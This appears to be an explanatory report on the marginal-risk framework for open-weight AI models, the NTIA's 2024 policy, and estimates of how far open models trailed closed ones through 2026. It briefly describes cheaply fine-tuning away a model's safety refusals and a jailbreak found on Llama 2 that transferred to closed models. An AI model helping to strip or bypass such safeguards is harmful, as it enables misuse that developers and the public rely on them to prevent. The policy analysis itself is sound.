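# Marginal risk and open-weight AI models: how the 2024 claims compare with the record to 2026

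## What did researchers claim about open-weight models in 2024?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, use and modify. Weights are the numbers a model acquires during training, and they determine its output for any input. Meta's Llama language models and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion are examples of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own or a partner's service. Supporters of open release cite competition, scientific research and transparency, while opponents worry about misuse, because a developer who has published the weights no longer controls who uses them or for what.

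In February 2024, twenty-five researchers from universities, companies and civil society organisations proposed making the argument about misuse more exact by asking how much risk an open release adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. They called this the marginal risk. By July, a US government agency was using the same test.

### Why developers cannot recall or monitor released weights

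Everyone who uses a closed model sends requests to a server that the developer or a partner runs. The developer can therefore record the requests, filter them, close an account or withdraw the model. None of this works once a copy of the weights sits on somebody else's machine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, listed five properties that set open models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, the inability to withdraw it, and weaker monitoring. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that serves as the base for many applications.)

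Developers cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights, because the weights are an ordinary computer file. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can pass it on. Meta offered its first LLaMA models in March 2023 only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights quickly leaked. Developers also cannot monitor people who run a model on a personal computer or on rented general-purpose servers. They could arrange oversight only through a company that hosts that particular model, because only that company knows which model its customers are using.

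Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, lets a hospital or a speaker of Thai adapt a model to local needs, but it also lets anyone remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US President from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cited an estimate that the safety features of one version of Llama 2 could be removed for less than $200 without reducing its performance.

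The division between open and closed models is less clear than these contrasts suggest. Developers may release weights with or without the training data and code, and under licences of varying strictness. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divided openness into many separate components and distinguished an open model from the finished product around it, which may have its own filters. Users can also word requests to get past a closed model's safeguards, which is called "jailbreaking", and some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, which can weaken refusals. Kapoor and colleagues still used the simple division because most of the risks people attribute to open models begin when the developer gives up exclusive control.

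### Marginal risk, baselines and uplift

Marginal risk has meaning only against a baseline, the existing technology or situation with which an analyst compares the release. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University policy brief published two months before the paper by the same lead authors, named two baselines: closed models, and pre-existing technology such as search engines. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If a closed model will write the same fraudulent email, an open model adds no risk relative to closed models, even if both let a fraudster do much more than a search engine would.

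Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with the baseline tools alone. Experimenters can measure it by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. Measuring uplift is not enough to determine marginal risk, because the harm to society also depends on how many people would try, what else they need, and how well existing defences hold.

Bommasani and colleagues applied the question to several ways of misusing a model. They argued that the bottleneck for disinformation is distribution, because false stories are already easy to write and platforms control who sees them. For biological weapons, they noted that the alarming information was also on Wikipedia, and that an attacker would still need a laboratory and experience in using one. They expected code-writing models to help both attackers and defenders find software flaws. They argued that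 the damage in phishing comes from the attached malware, which mail filters and browsers already look for. They reached no conclusion on voice-cloning fraud, although they thought closed providers could deter some of it by requiring a credit card and tracing recordings to accounts. The brief contained no new measurements to support these arguments.

Sexual imagery was the exception. People had already used open image generators to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Closed models had comparatively effective safeguards against such imagery. Bommasani and colleagues added that licensing rules aimed at the most expensive models would not cover image generators, which take far less computing power to train.

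### The six steps

The February paper by Kapoor and colleagues turned the question into a procedure based on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, how, and with what resources. Spear phishing, which is fraud by emails tailored to a particular victim, can illustrate the procedure. The first step is threat identification, in which the analyst names the harm and the people who would commit it, since a lone fraudster and a state agency have different methods. The second is to assess the existing risk in the absence of open models, which here means how much damage such emails already do. The third is to set out existing defences, which here include spam filters and operating system warnings, and for other harms include criminal law.

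The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step, after establishing in the earlier steps what would count. A language model that repeats information from an encyclopedia duplicates an existing risk, and a machine-written email that the usual filters catch adds little risk. A model does add risk if it gives people an ability they lacked or produces more harmful material than the police can handle. Kapoor and colleagues allowed several baselines for this step, including hypothetical ones. Anyone comparing open release with closed release has to examine how well the closed model's safeguards work in practice.

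The fifth step is to assess how easy it is to defend against any new risk, including with the help of AI. The sixth is to state uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run. This last step gives the framework much of its value for later readers, because analysts have to write down what would make their conclusions stop holding.

### Two worked examples

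Kapoor and colleagues took two misuse vectors through all six steps, and called the results preliminary.

One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The possible attackers ranged from individual hackers to state-backed groups. On existing risk, the authors observed that attackers have a built-in advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. Attackers also had good tools before language models arrived. Fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks, had been in use for many years, and Metasploit, a toolkit for testing break-ins, was free. Defenders ran the same tools on their own systems, used several layers of protection, and paid outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting flaws.

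The researchers looked for evidence of marginal risk but knew of no malicious users who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. Advertisements on the dark web offered tools for this, but it was unclear whether they used open models. Closed models also had less of a safety advantage than it might seem, because most requests to find a flaw in code are legitimate and a provider monitoring its own service would struggle to identify the attackers. In an appendix, ChatGPT and Llama 2 answered the same question about code from a recently disclosed vulnerability, and both recognised the danger of a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than the allotted memory can hold.

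Defence looked feasible because Google had used language models to extend the reach of a fuzzing service for open-source software and to explain suspicious files, and because defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time.

That verdict assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best vulnerability-detection tools, including tools built on open models, and that they would invest in those tools and change their security practices accordingly. It also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would "not change dramatically as the capabilities of models improve". Kapoor and colleagues stated these assumptions but did not test them or present them as forecasts. The verdict did not cover writing malware, which they said is a different threat that needs its own analysis. They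 criticised discussions that lump it together with vulnerability detection under "cybersecurity".

Their other example was digitally altered NCII. The offenders are typically individuals or online groups who make images of acquaintances and public figures. The existing risk was serious. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram, running on simpler technology, had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences against creating the images were weak, since the software runs on consumer devices and had spread widely. Defences against distributing them were somewhat better, as the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known images across platforms.

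The researchers judged that open image models added considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), compared with both Photoshop and closed image generators, and that plausible defences would be difficult. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and once someone had shared that model, people without skill could use it more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed generators could enforce restrictions that users of open ones got round with little effort. The evidence also included documented incidents with identifiable victims, which the cyber example lacked. Stopping the spread of image models was generally not feasible because many run on a phone or laptop, and future safeguards would not help with models already in circulation. The researchers favoured action against models tailored to produce NCII and against distribution of the images, but doubted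 how far legislation could reach anonymous or encrypted channels.

Both verdicts came from the same method and concern models that anyone could download and that could not be withdrawn after release. The verdicts differed because the two cases differed in the tools offenders already had, the skill they needed, and the position of the defenders.

### The seven earlier studies

The paper's best-known result is that six of the seven earlier studies it assessed were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues chose one study that discussed openness for each of seven misuse vectors and scored it on the six steps. The only one they found complete was a 2023 report on child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, who found that under 1% of the material on specialised forums was photorealistic and computer-generated, traced most of that to Stable Diffusion, and examined what platforms, developers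 and the law could do.

Studies typically did not fully compare the risks with and without open models. In a study of spear phishing, Hazell described the threat well but wrote little about how effectively mail services and operating systems would stop the emails. In a study of influence operations, Musser calculated how much money propagandists could save on writing but left out the costs of distribution, which Kapoor and colleagues thought were likely to be larger.

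According to the paper, an incomplete score means that a study is insufficient evidence of increased marginal risk on its own, not that its analysis is flawed. For example, the paper marked a study of NCII by Lakatos as incomplete, partly because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop, yet the paper's own worked example found the marginal risk of NCII to be considerable. The sample was also small, with one study for each vector, and studies were scored whether or not they had attempted any comparison with a baseline. It is fair to conclude from the scores that evidence was missing, but not that the risk was small, except where the paper worked through the case itself.

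*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a summary published by Stanford HAI in 2024, explicitly warns that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will not arise later, as the underlying assumptions change.

### What the framework left out

Kapoor and colleagues also described the framework's limits. It cannot be used to determine whether a developer should release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits against the marginal risk and does not count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The paper discusses benefits at length, but separately. The framework also does not cover "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody yet understands at all. Applying it can show that model developers and social media platforms ought to coordinate, but cannot make them do so. In a footnote, the authors excluded scenarios in which AI systems themselves take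 over, which they called speculative.

Later evidence on the topics the paper excludes, such as AI systems escaping human control, can neither confirm nor refute its claims.

Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and GitHub. The lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford. The conference version, *Position* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), appeared in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its abstract uses Llama 3 instead of Llama 2 as the example of an open model, but the conclusions are the same.

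### The case for holding weights back

Two papers from the autumn of 2023 argued the opposing case. One of them, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, described how open models could serve disinformation, spear phishing and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Basdevant and colleagues cited it as an example of the view that restricting access to open models is a key way to reduce such harms. NTIA relied on it for two technical points. The first is that protections that work on a hosted service, such as screening customers' fine-tuning data, do not work reliably once the customer has the weights. The second is that experiments on open models can expose weaknesses in closed ones. For example, a jailbreak that researchers found on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. This second point complicates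 the comparison between open and closed release, because an open release can make the closed models it is compared with less safe.

In the other paper, Gopal and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked whether releasing the weights of "future large language models" would give widespread access to pandemic agents. The threat they considered was that people without training could obtain and make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They argued that nobody can stop third parties from removing the safeguards of a model with public weights, so avoiding the spread of weights appeared "necessary – but not sufficient" to prevent mass harm from highly capable AI. They also proposed legal liability and insurance. Stanford HAI's summary describes the main recommendation as, in essence, a ban on open foundation models, which is stronger than the wording of the sentence it quotes.

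Kapoor and colleagues gave the biology paper full credit on one of six steps, identifying the threat. They mainly criticised it for not comparing the model's information with what was already on the internet, and pointed to two studies from early 2024, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet alone. They also marked Seger and colleagues down on cyber risk for not describing how common malware attacks already were, giving evidence that open models had contributed to any, or comparing open models with closed ones.

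The criticism was fair for existing models. However, both titles refer to more capable systems ("highly capable" models in one and "future" models in the other), and a trial with 2023 models cannot refute a claim about later ones. The underlying disagreement was about the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to demonstrate a significant marginal risk before governments considered further intervention, and even then their example was strengthening downstream defences. Gopal and colleagues saw a reason to act first, because weights cannot be recalled after release and the remedy would no longer be available by the time harm was proven.

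### The NTIA report

A US executive order of October 2023 asked for a report on models with widely available weights. NTIA, part of the Department of Commerce, collected 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024.

NTIA adopted marginal risk as its standard and made the baselines stricter. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller AI models. For decisions about restricting weights, the risk also had to be greater than that from open models already in circulation. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not by itself make it wise to release another. Following the executive order, the report limited its scope to models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Many image generators used to make non-consensual intimate imagery are smaller, but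 the report discusses such imagery anyway.

NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over publicly available sources for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but that future models might. It found the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear, and thought that help with phishing and other deception might be the most significant near-term effect. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and prepare to act. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) limited this advice to currently available systems.

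An appendix shows how monitoring might lead to action. Officials would track how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and how tightly the law controls the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make one with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials.

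NTIA acknowledged that under this plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after the release it should have prevented, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It also said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. As a remedy, it proposed studying closed models for early warning and measuring the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

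### Who expected open models to stay behind?

The runway is useful only if open models lag behind closed ones. Later discussion of marginal risk often depends on that lag, but the February paper did not predict one. The nearest passage is in the section on benefits, where Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of open models generally do not see the user feedback and interaction logs that help closed developers improve their products, and that heavy customisation fragments use and reduces economies of scale. They describe this as a possible limit on innovation, do not say how long it would last, and mention that merging models might offset it. The appendices contain no forecast of a lag either. The assumption about defenders' tools concerns attackers and defenders, not a gap between open and closed models, and it explicitly counts open models among the tools that defenders would use.

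In October 2024, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues published *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, an article on regulation, in *Science*. Its abstract discusses policies that could disproportionately damage the ecosystem around open models, but includes no prediction about the gap between open and closed models.

The NTIA report expressed the expectation of a lag much more clearly. It said open models were likely to show behaviour and performance similar to those of leading closed models "within months or years". NTIA also thought open weights were unlikely to affect the most advanced part of the industry very much, given the cost of computing power, and it quoted the February paper's remark about user feedback when discussing limits on research and development. But it did not predict a permanent gap, and it wanted the government to notice when an open model was about to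 catch up with or surpass a closed one.

In public comments to NTIA, organisations with interests on both sides of the debate estimated how far open models then lagged behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the lag at around a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, thought the gap was closing. By its count, the open model GPT-J took about 28 months to approach the performance of GPT-2, whereas Llama 2 rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight. Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI declined to give a general figure, though EleutherAI said the main obstacle for open models was funding.

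Some commenters also drew policy conclusions that did not follow from the framework. The software company Databricks told NTIA that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks, and that developers should be free to release the weights of even the most capable models. Kapoor and colleagues had said that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks.

The table lists the claims from this period that later evidence can test. A "finding" is a conclusion from evidence or analysis at the time, an "assumption" is a condition or expectation that an argument relied on, and a "reading by others" is a conclusion others drew that goes beyond what Kapoor and colleagues wrote.

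| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| For most misuse vectors, existing research cannot establish the marginal risk of open models | Kapoor and colleagues | Finding |
| Open models add little risk in automated vulnerability detection | Kapoor and colleagues | Finding, preliminary |
| Defenders will keep better access to the best vulnerability-detection tools, and will invest in using them | Kapoor and colleagues | Assumption |
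| Better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence | Kapoor and colleagues | Assumption |
| Open image models add considerable NCII risk, and defence is hard | Kapoor and colleagues | Finding, preliminary |
| Distribution limits disinformation, and existing filters limit phishing, more than the writing does | Bommasani and colleagues | Assumption |
| No current model gives uplift over public sources for biological and similar weapons | NTIA | Finding |
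| Future open models could let people without training obtain pandemic pathogens | Gopal and colleagues | Assumption |
| Open models match closed ones after months or years, which leaves time to act | NTIA | Assumption |
| Open models will stay behind closed ones | No forecast of this kind in Kapoor and colleagues | Reading by others |
| Marginal risk is low enough to justify open release even at the frontier | Databricks, in its comment to NTIA | Reading by others |

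## How far behind closed models have open-weight models been?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on one index that allows comparison over time. Other tests from the same year show lags of two to ten months. The lag matters for marginal risk because it is roughly how long a new ability is available only behind a developer's safeguards. In 2024, commenters told NTIA that this "policymaking runway" was six to 18 months.

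### How to calculate a lag

To measure an open model's lag, an analyst finds the first closed model that scored at least as high and subtracts the dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

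After that the lag grew by a day every day, because no better open model appeared, and it reached 93 days by 3 December. Analysts who measure the lag only on release days will therefore report shorter lags than those who average it over every day. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time, but nobody outside the company could download the model until November.

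A gap in score does not convert into a lag in days at a fixed rate, because closed models improve in jumps. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. On Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro was initially three points behind the leader, with 55 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. The score gap had roughly quadrupled, while the time lag could have grown by six weeks at most.

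Lags calculated this way also measure only how long open developers took to reach levels they have already reached. They exclude any closed model that no open model has matched yet.

### The main releases, July 2024 to December 2026

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Raschka's lag of 71 days matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. The two models are also within half a point of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found a longer lag. On four benchmarks typical of the period, Llama 3.1 405B had overtaken only the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

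DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and Raschka's lag of 130 days is counted from the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of that kind. Cloutier and colleagues again set a later date. They put R1 about 12 points behind at its release and counted the gap as closed only when DeepSeek published an improved version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

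Alibaba's Qwen3, released at the end of April 2025, was further behind, with a lag of seven and a half months. Its largest version scored 135.5 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-preview (134.6) and o1-mini (136.8), both released on 12 September 2024. A July update scored much higher, at 145.8, close to the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. These last two scores are from the 2026 edition of the index, which gives slightly different scores.

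OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025. It scored 140.8 on the 2026 edition, below the updated Qwen3. The first closed model to score higher was OpenAI's o1, released nearly eight months earlier in December 2024, although the margin of error for gpt-oss-120b is wide enough to include o3's score. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, two days after gpt-oss-120b.

Chinese companies released most of the leading open-weight models after that. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that it was the most capable Chinese model up to then, but still behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at software engineering and hacking.

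DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, and estimates of how far it trailed closed models ranged from about two to eight months. CAISI judged it about eight months behind the frontier. Hong, in the Korean outlet Digital Today, reported that as roughly the level of GPT-5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses the Intelligence Index, matches it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested it on short hacking tasks and found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

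Estimates of the lag agreed more closely for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Cloutier and colleagues found that it had passed GPT-5.2, six months after GPT-5.2's release. The tracker matched it with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding benchmarks, which would mean a lag of at most two months.

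Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Raschka puts the lag at 95 days. If Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, counting back 95 days gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Cloutier and colleagues scored K3 above Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks but preferred Fable for their daily work.

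Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, before the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The closed model most often mentioned alongside it is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models can build complete software attacks without human help. This does not mean that the two models are equally good at it.

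The latest releases are Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, matched Claude Fable 5 after 175 days, which puts it about three months behind Kimi.

### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in late 2024 and at three months in October 2025. Most of the difference must come from the change of method rather than from a narrowing gap, because the three-month figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period when Epoch AI arrived at a year.

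In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient rule. When it instead required only that the open model's score be higher, the average lag was six months.

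The average score gap over the same months was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Another comparison from 2026 analyzed 17 benchmarks separately. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open model doing the same. About 110 such intervals gave a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

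Two government institutes and several private groups have also estimated the lag for hacking ability alone. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported GLM-5.3's result on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which summarizes a study that rated tasks by how long they take a human expert, gives a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

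| Date | Estimate by | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General ability** | | | |
| Late 2024 | Epoch AI | About 12 months | Benchmark scores and training compute |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months | ECI, average since January 2023 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | ECI, daily average for January to May 2026 |
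| 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) | Time between first closed and first open model past each threshold |
| Mid-2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index |
| July 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 on public and private benchmarks |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | 4.8–6 months | Time to match the first closed models of the current generation |
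| December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index |
| **Cyber ability** | | | |
| 2026 | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | 5.7 months | GLM-5, by length of task completed |
| July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months | Short tasks and simulated networks |
| October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index |

The two later cyber estimates are not enough to show that the gap widened between July and October, because they come from different tests and open models, and their ranges overlap. However, AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

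### Why the estimates differ

Contamination is one reason benchmarks can understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data if they are on the internet, and developers can also train on very similar tasks. Both raise the score more than the ability it is supposed to measure. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones, and it expects its own estimate of the lag to be too low for this reason.

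In CAISI's tests, the gap between the open-weight GLM-5.2 and the closed GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults to repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Contamination, where test problems appear in a model's training data, probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, also dropped from 87% to 61%, so some of the difference must come from the tasks themselves.

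Private tests can instead understate a model's ability. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation can make a model perform slightly worse than it should. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developer's results.

The lag also depends on the kind of task. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, but seven points lower on software repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

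AISI found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. On short tasks that test one skill at a time, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a company network, which require dozens of steps in sequence, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber tasks even at release, so DeepSeek's lag on the simulated attack was longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months. AISI gave the simulations less weight because it had fewer of them, and because a model can get stuck through poor long-term planning as well as lack of hacking skill.

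Limits on tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, can also change results. A model that must stop early may fail a task it could have finished. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, a limit of ten million tokens on tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from about 3 expert hours to 10.5. If open models gain less from extra tokens, a low limit hides part of the gap. That did not seem to happen in AISI's short tasks, where the open models still matched the same closed ones after AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

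Finally, nearly all these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Companies finish training a model before they release it, and sometimes they never release it widely. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 a full 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. Every lag would be months longer if it were measured from the end of the closed model's training.

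The right starting point for measuring the lag depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to judge what an open release adds to a criminal's abilities, the baseline is what the criminal could already use, so models kept inside a company do not count. If it is to judge how much warning defenders and governments can get, the lag should be measured from when somebody first has the ability and can tell them about it. Anthropic tried to use that extra time through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview.

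### Distillation and other ways of catching up

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a closed model and fine-tunes its own model to give similar answers. This costs less than working out from scratch how to produce them. Because distillation requires a closed model that is already in use, it can help a developer follow more closely but offers no obvious way to get ahead.

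Cloutier and colleagues regard distillation as part of a recurring cycle. A leading company finds a new approach, such as having models reason at length or work as agents, and moves ahead. Its rivals work out what it did and copy it, and distillation makes the copying faster.

How much Chinese developers depend on distillation became a political dispute in 2026. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a wave of accusations in the autumn from Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI. Chinese companies released no flagship model for about two months after Anthropic tightened its defences, and some observers took this as confirmation of the accusations. Moonshot had already denied that Kimi K3 was a copy of existing models and credited its progress to original work on the model's architecture. In 佘's view, the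 release of K3.1 Pro in October disproved the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation alone.

It counts against the strongest version of the accusation, but it does not show that Moonshot used no distillation. The company could have collected outputs before the defences were tightened, and a new architecture does not rule out training on another model's answers. Each company in the dispute also has a commercial interest in its own account. If distillation explains much of the catching up, the closed developers partly control the lag, because competitors cannot query a model they cannot access.

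### Did the gap shrink steadily?

Sources disagree about how the gap between open-weight and closed models has changed. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. Epoch AI's averages are weak evidence of the same trend, at three months for the period up to October 2025 and four months for early 2026.

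In the tracker based on the Intelligence Index, by contrast, the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months and stayed there. In Raschka's figures, R1's lag of 130 days was longer than the lags of Llama 3.1 405B before it and both Kimi models after it.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case for a lasting trend. By their count, the time open developers need to match the first closed model of a generation has fallen by about half with each generation. It took them 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents, where Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5. But this measures the distance to the first model of a generation, not to the current leader. Because OpenAI and Anthropic went from releasing a new model every 213 days in the early period to one every 51 days, open developers can match the first model sooner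 and still trail several newer ones.

The evidence fits a lag that varies by several months, shortening with each strong open release and lengthening with each strong closed one. Cybersecurity is the only area where a single institution, AISI, compared 2025 with 2026 and found that the lag had clearly shortened, and its 2025 figures come from internal tests.

### From downloadable weights to home computers

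Anyone can download the largest open models, but few people own the hardware to run them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and CAISI used data-centre processors to test GLM-5.2. Most users have to rent computing power or use a hosting company.

Smaller models take longer to reach the same level. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. One likely reason the lag is this short is that developers now train open models on far more data for their size. By Epoch AI's count, training data per active parameter (a parameter the model uses for a given piece of text) has roughly tripled every year since 2022.

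Once a model of similar ability can run on a home computer, its users no longer depend on a hosting company that could refuse them service.

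## What did developers test before releasing their weights?

Developers cannot recall released weights, so their most useful tests are the ones they run before release. Before publishing Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Meta tested whether the model helped people plan or carry out attacks. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger version as dangerous as possible by retraining it. Each company completed three of the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. Useful evidence on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models comes from competitors and the US government, which tested the models after the weights were public.

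### Meta's experiments with human participants

Meta tested whether access to Llama 3.1 405B made people better at breaking into computers than a search engine alone did. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, recruited 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with both a search engine and Llama. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the network to taking full control of the machine. They supplied an unmoderated version of the model, so refusals should not have held anyone back.

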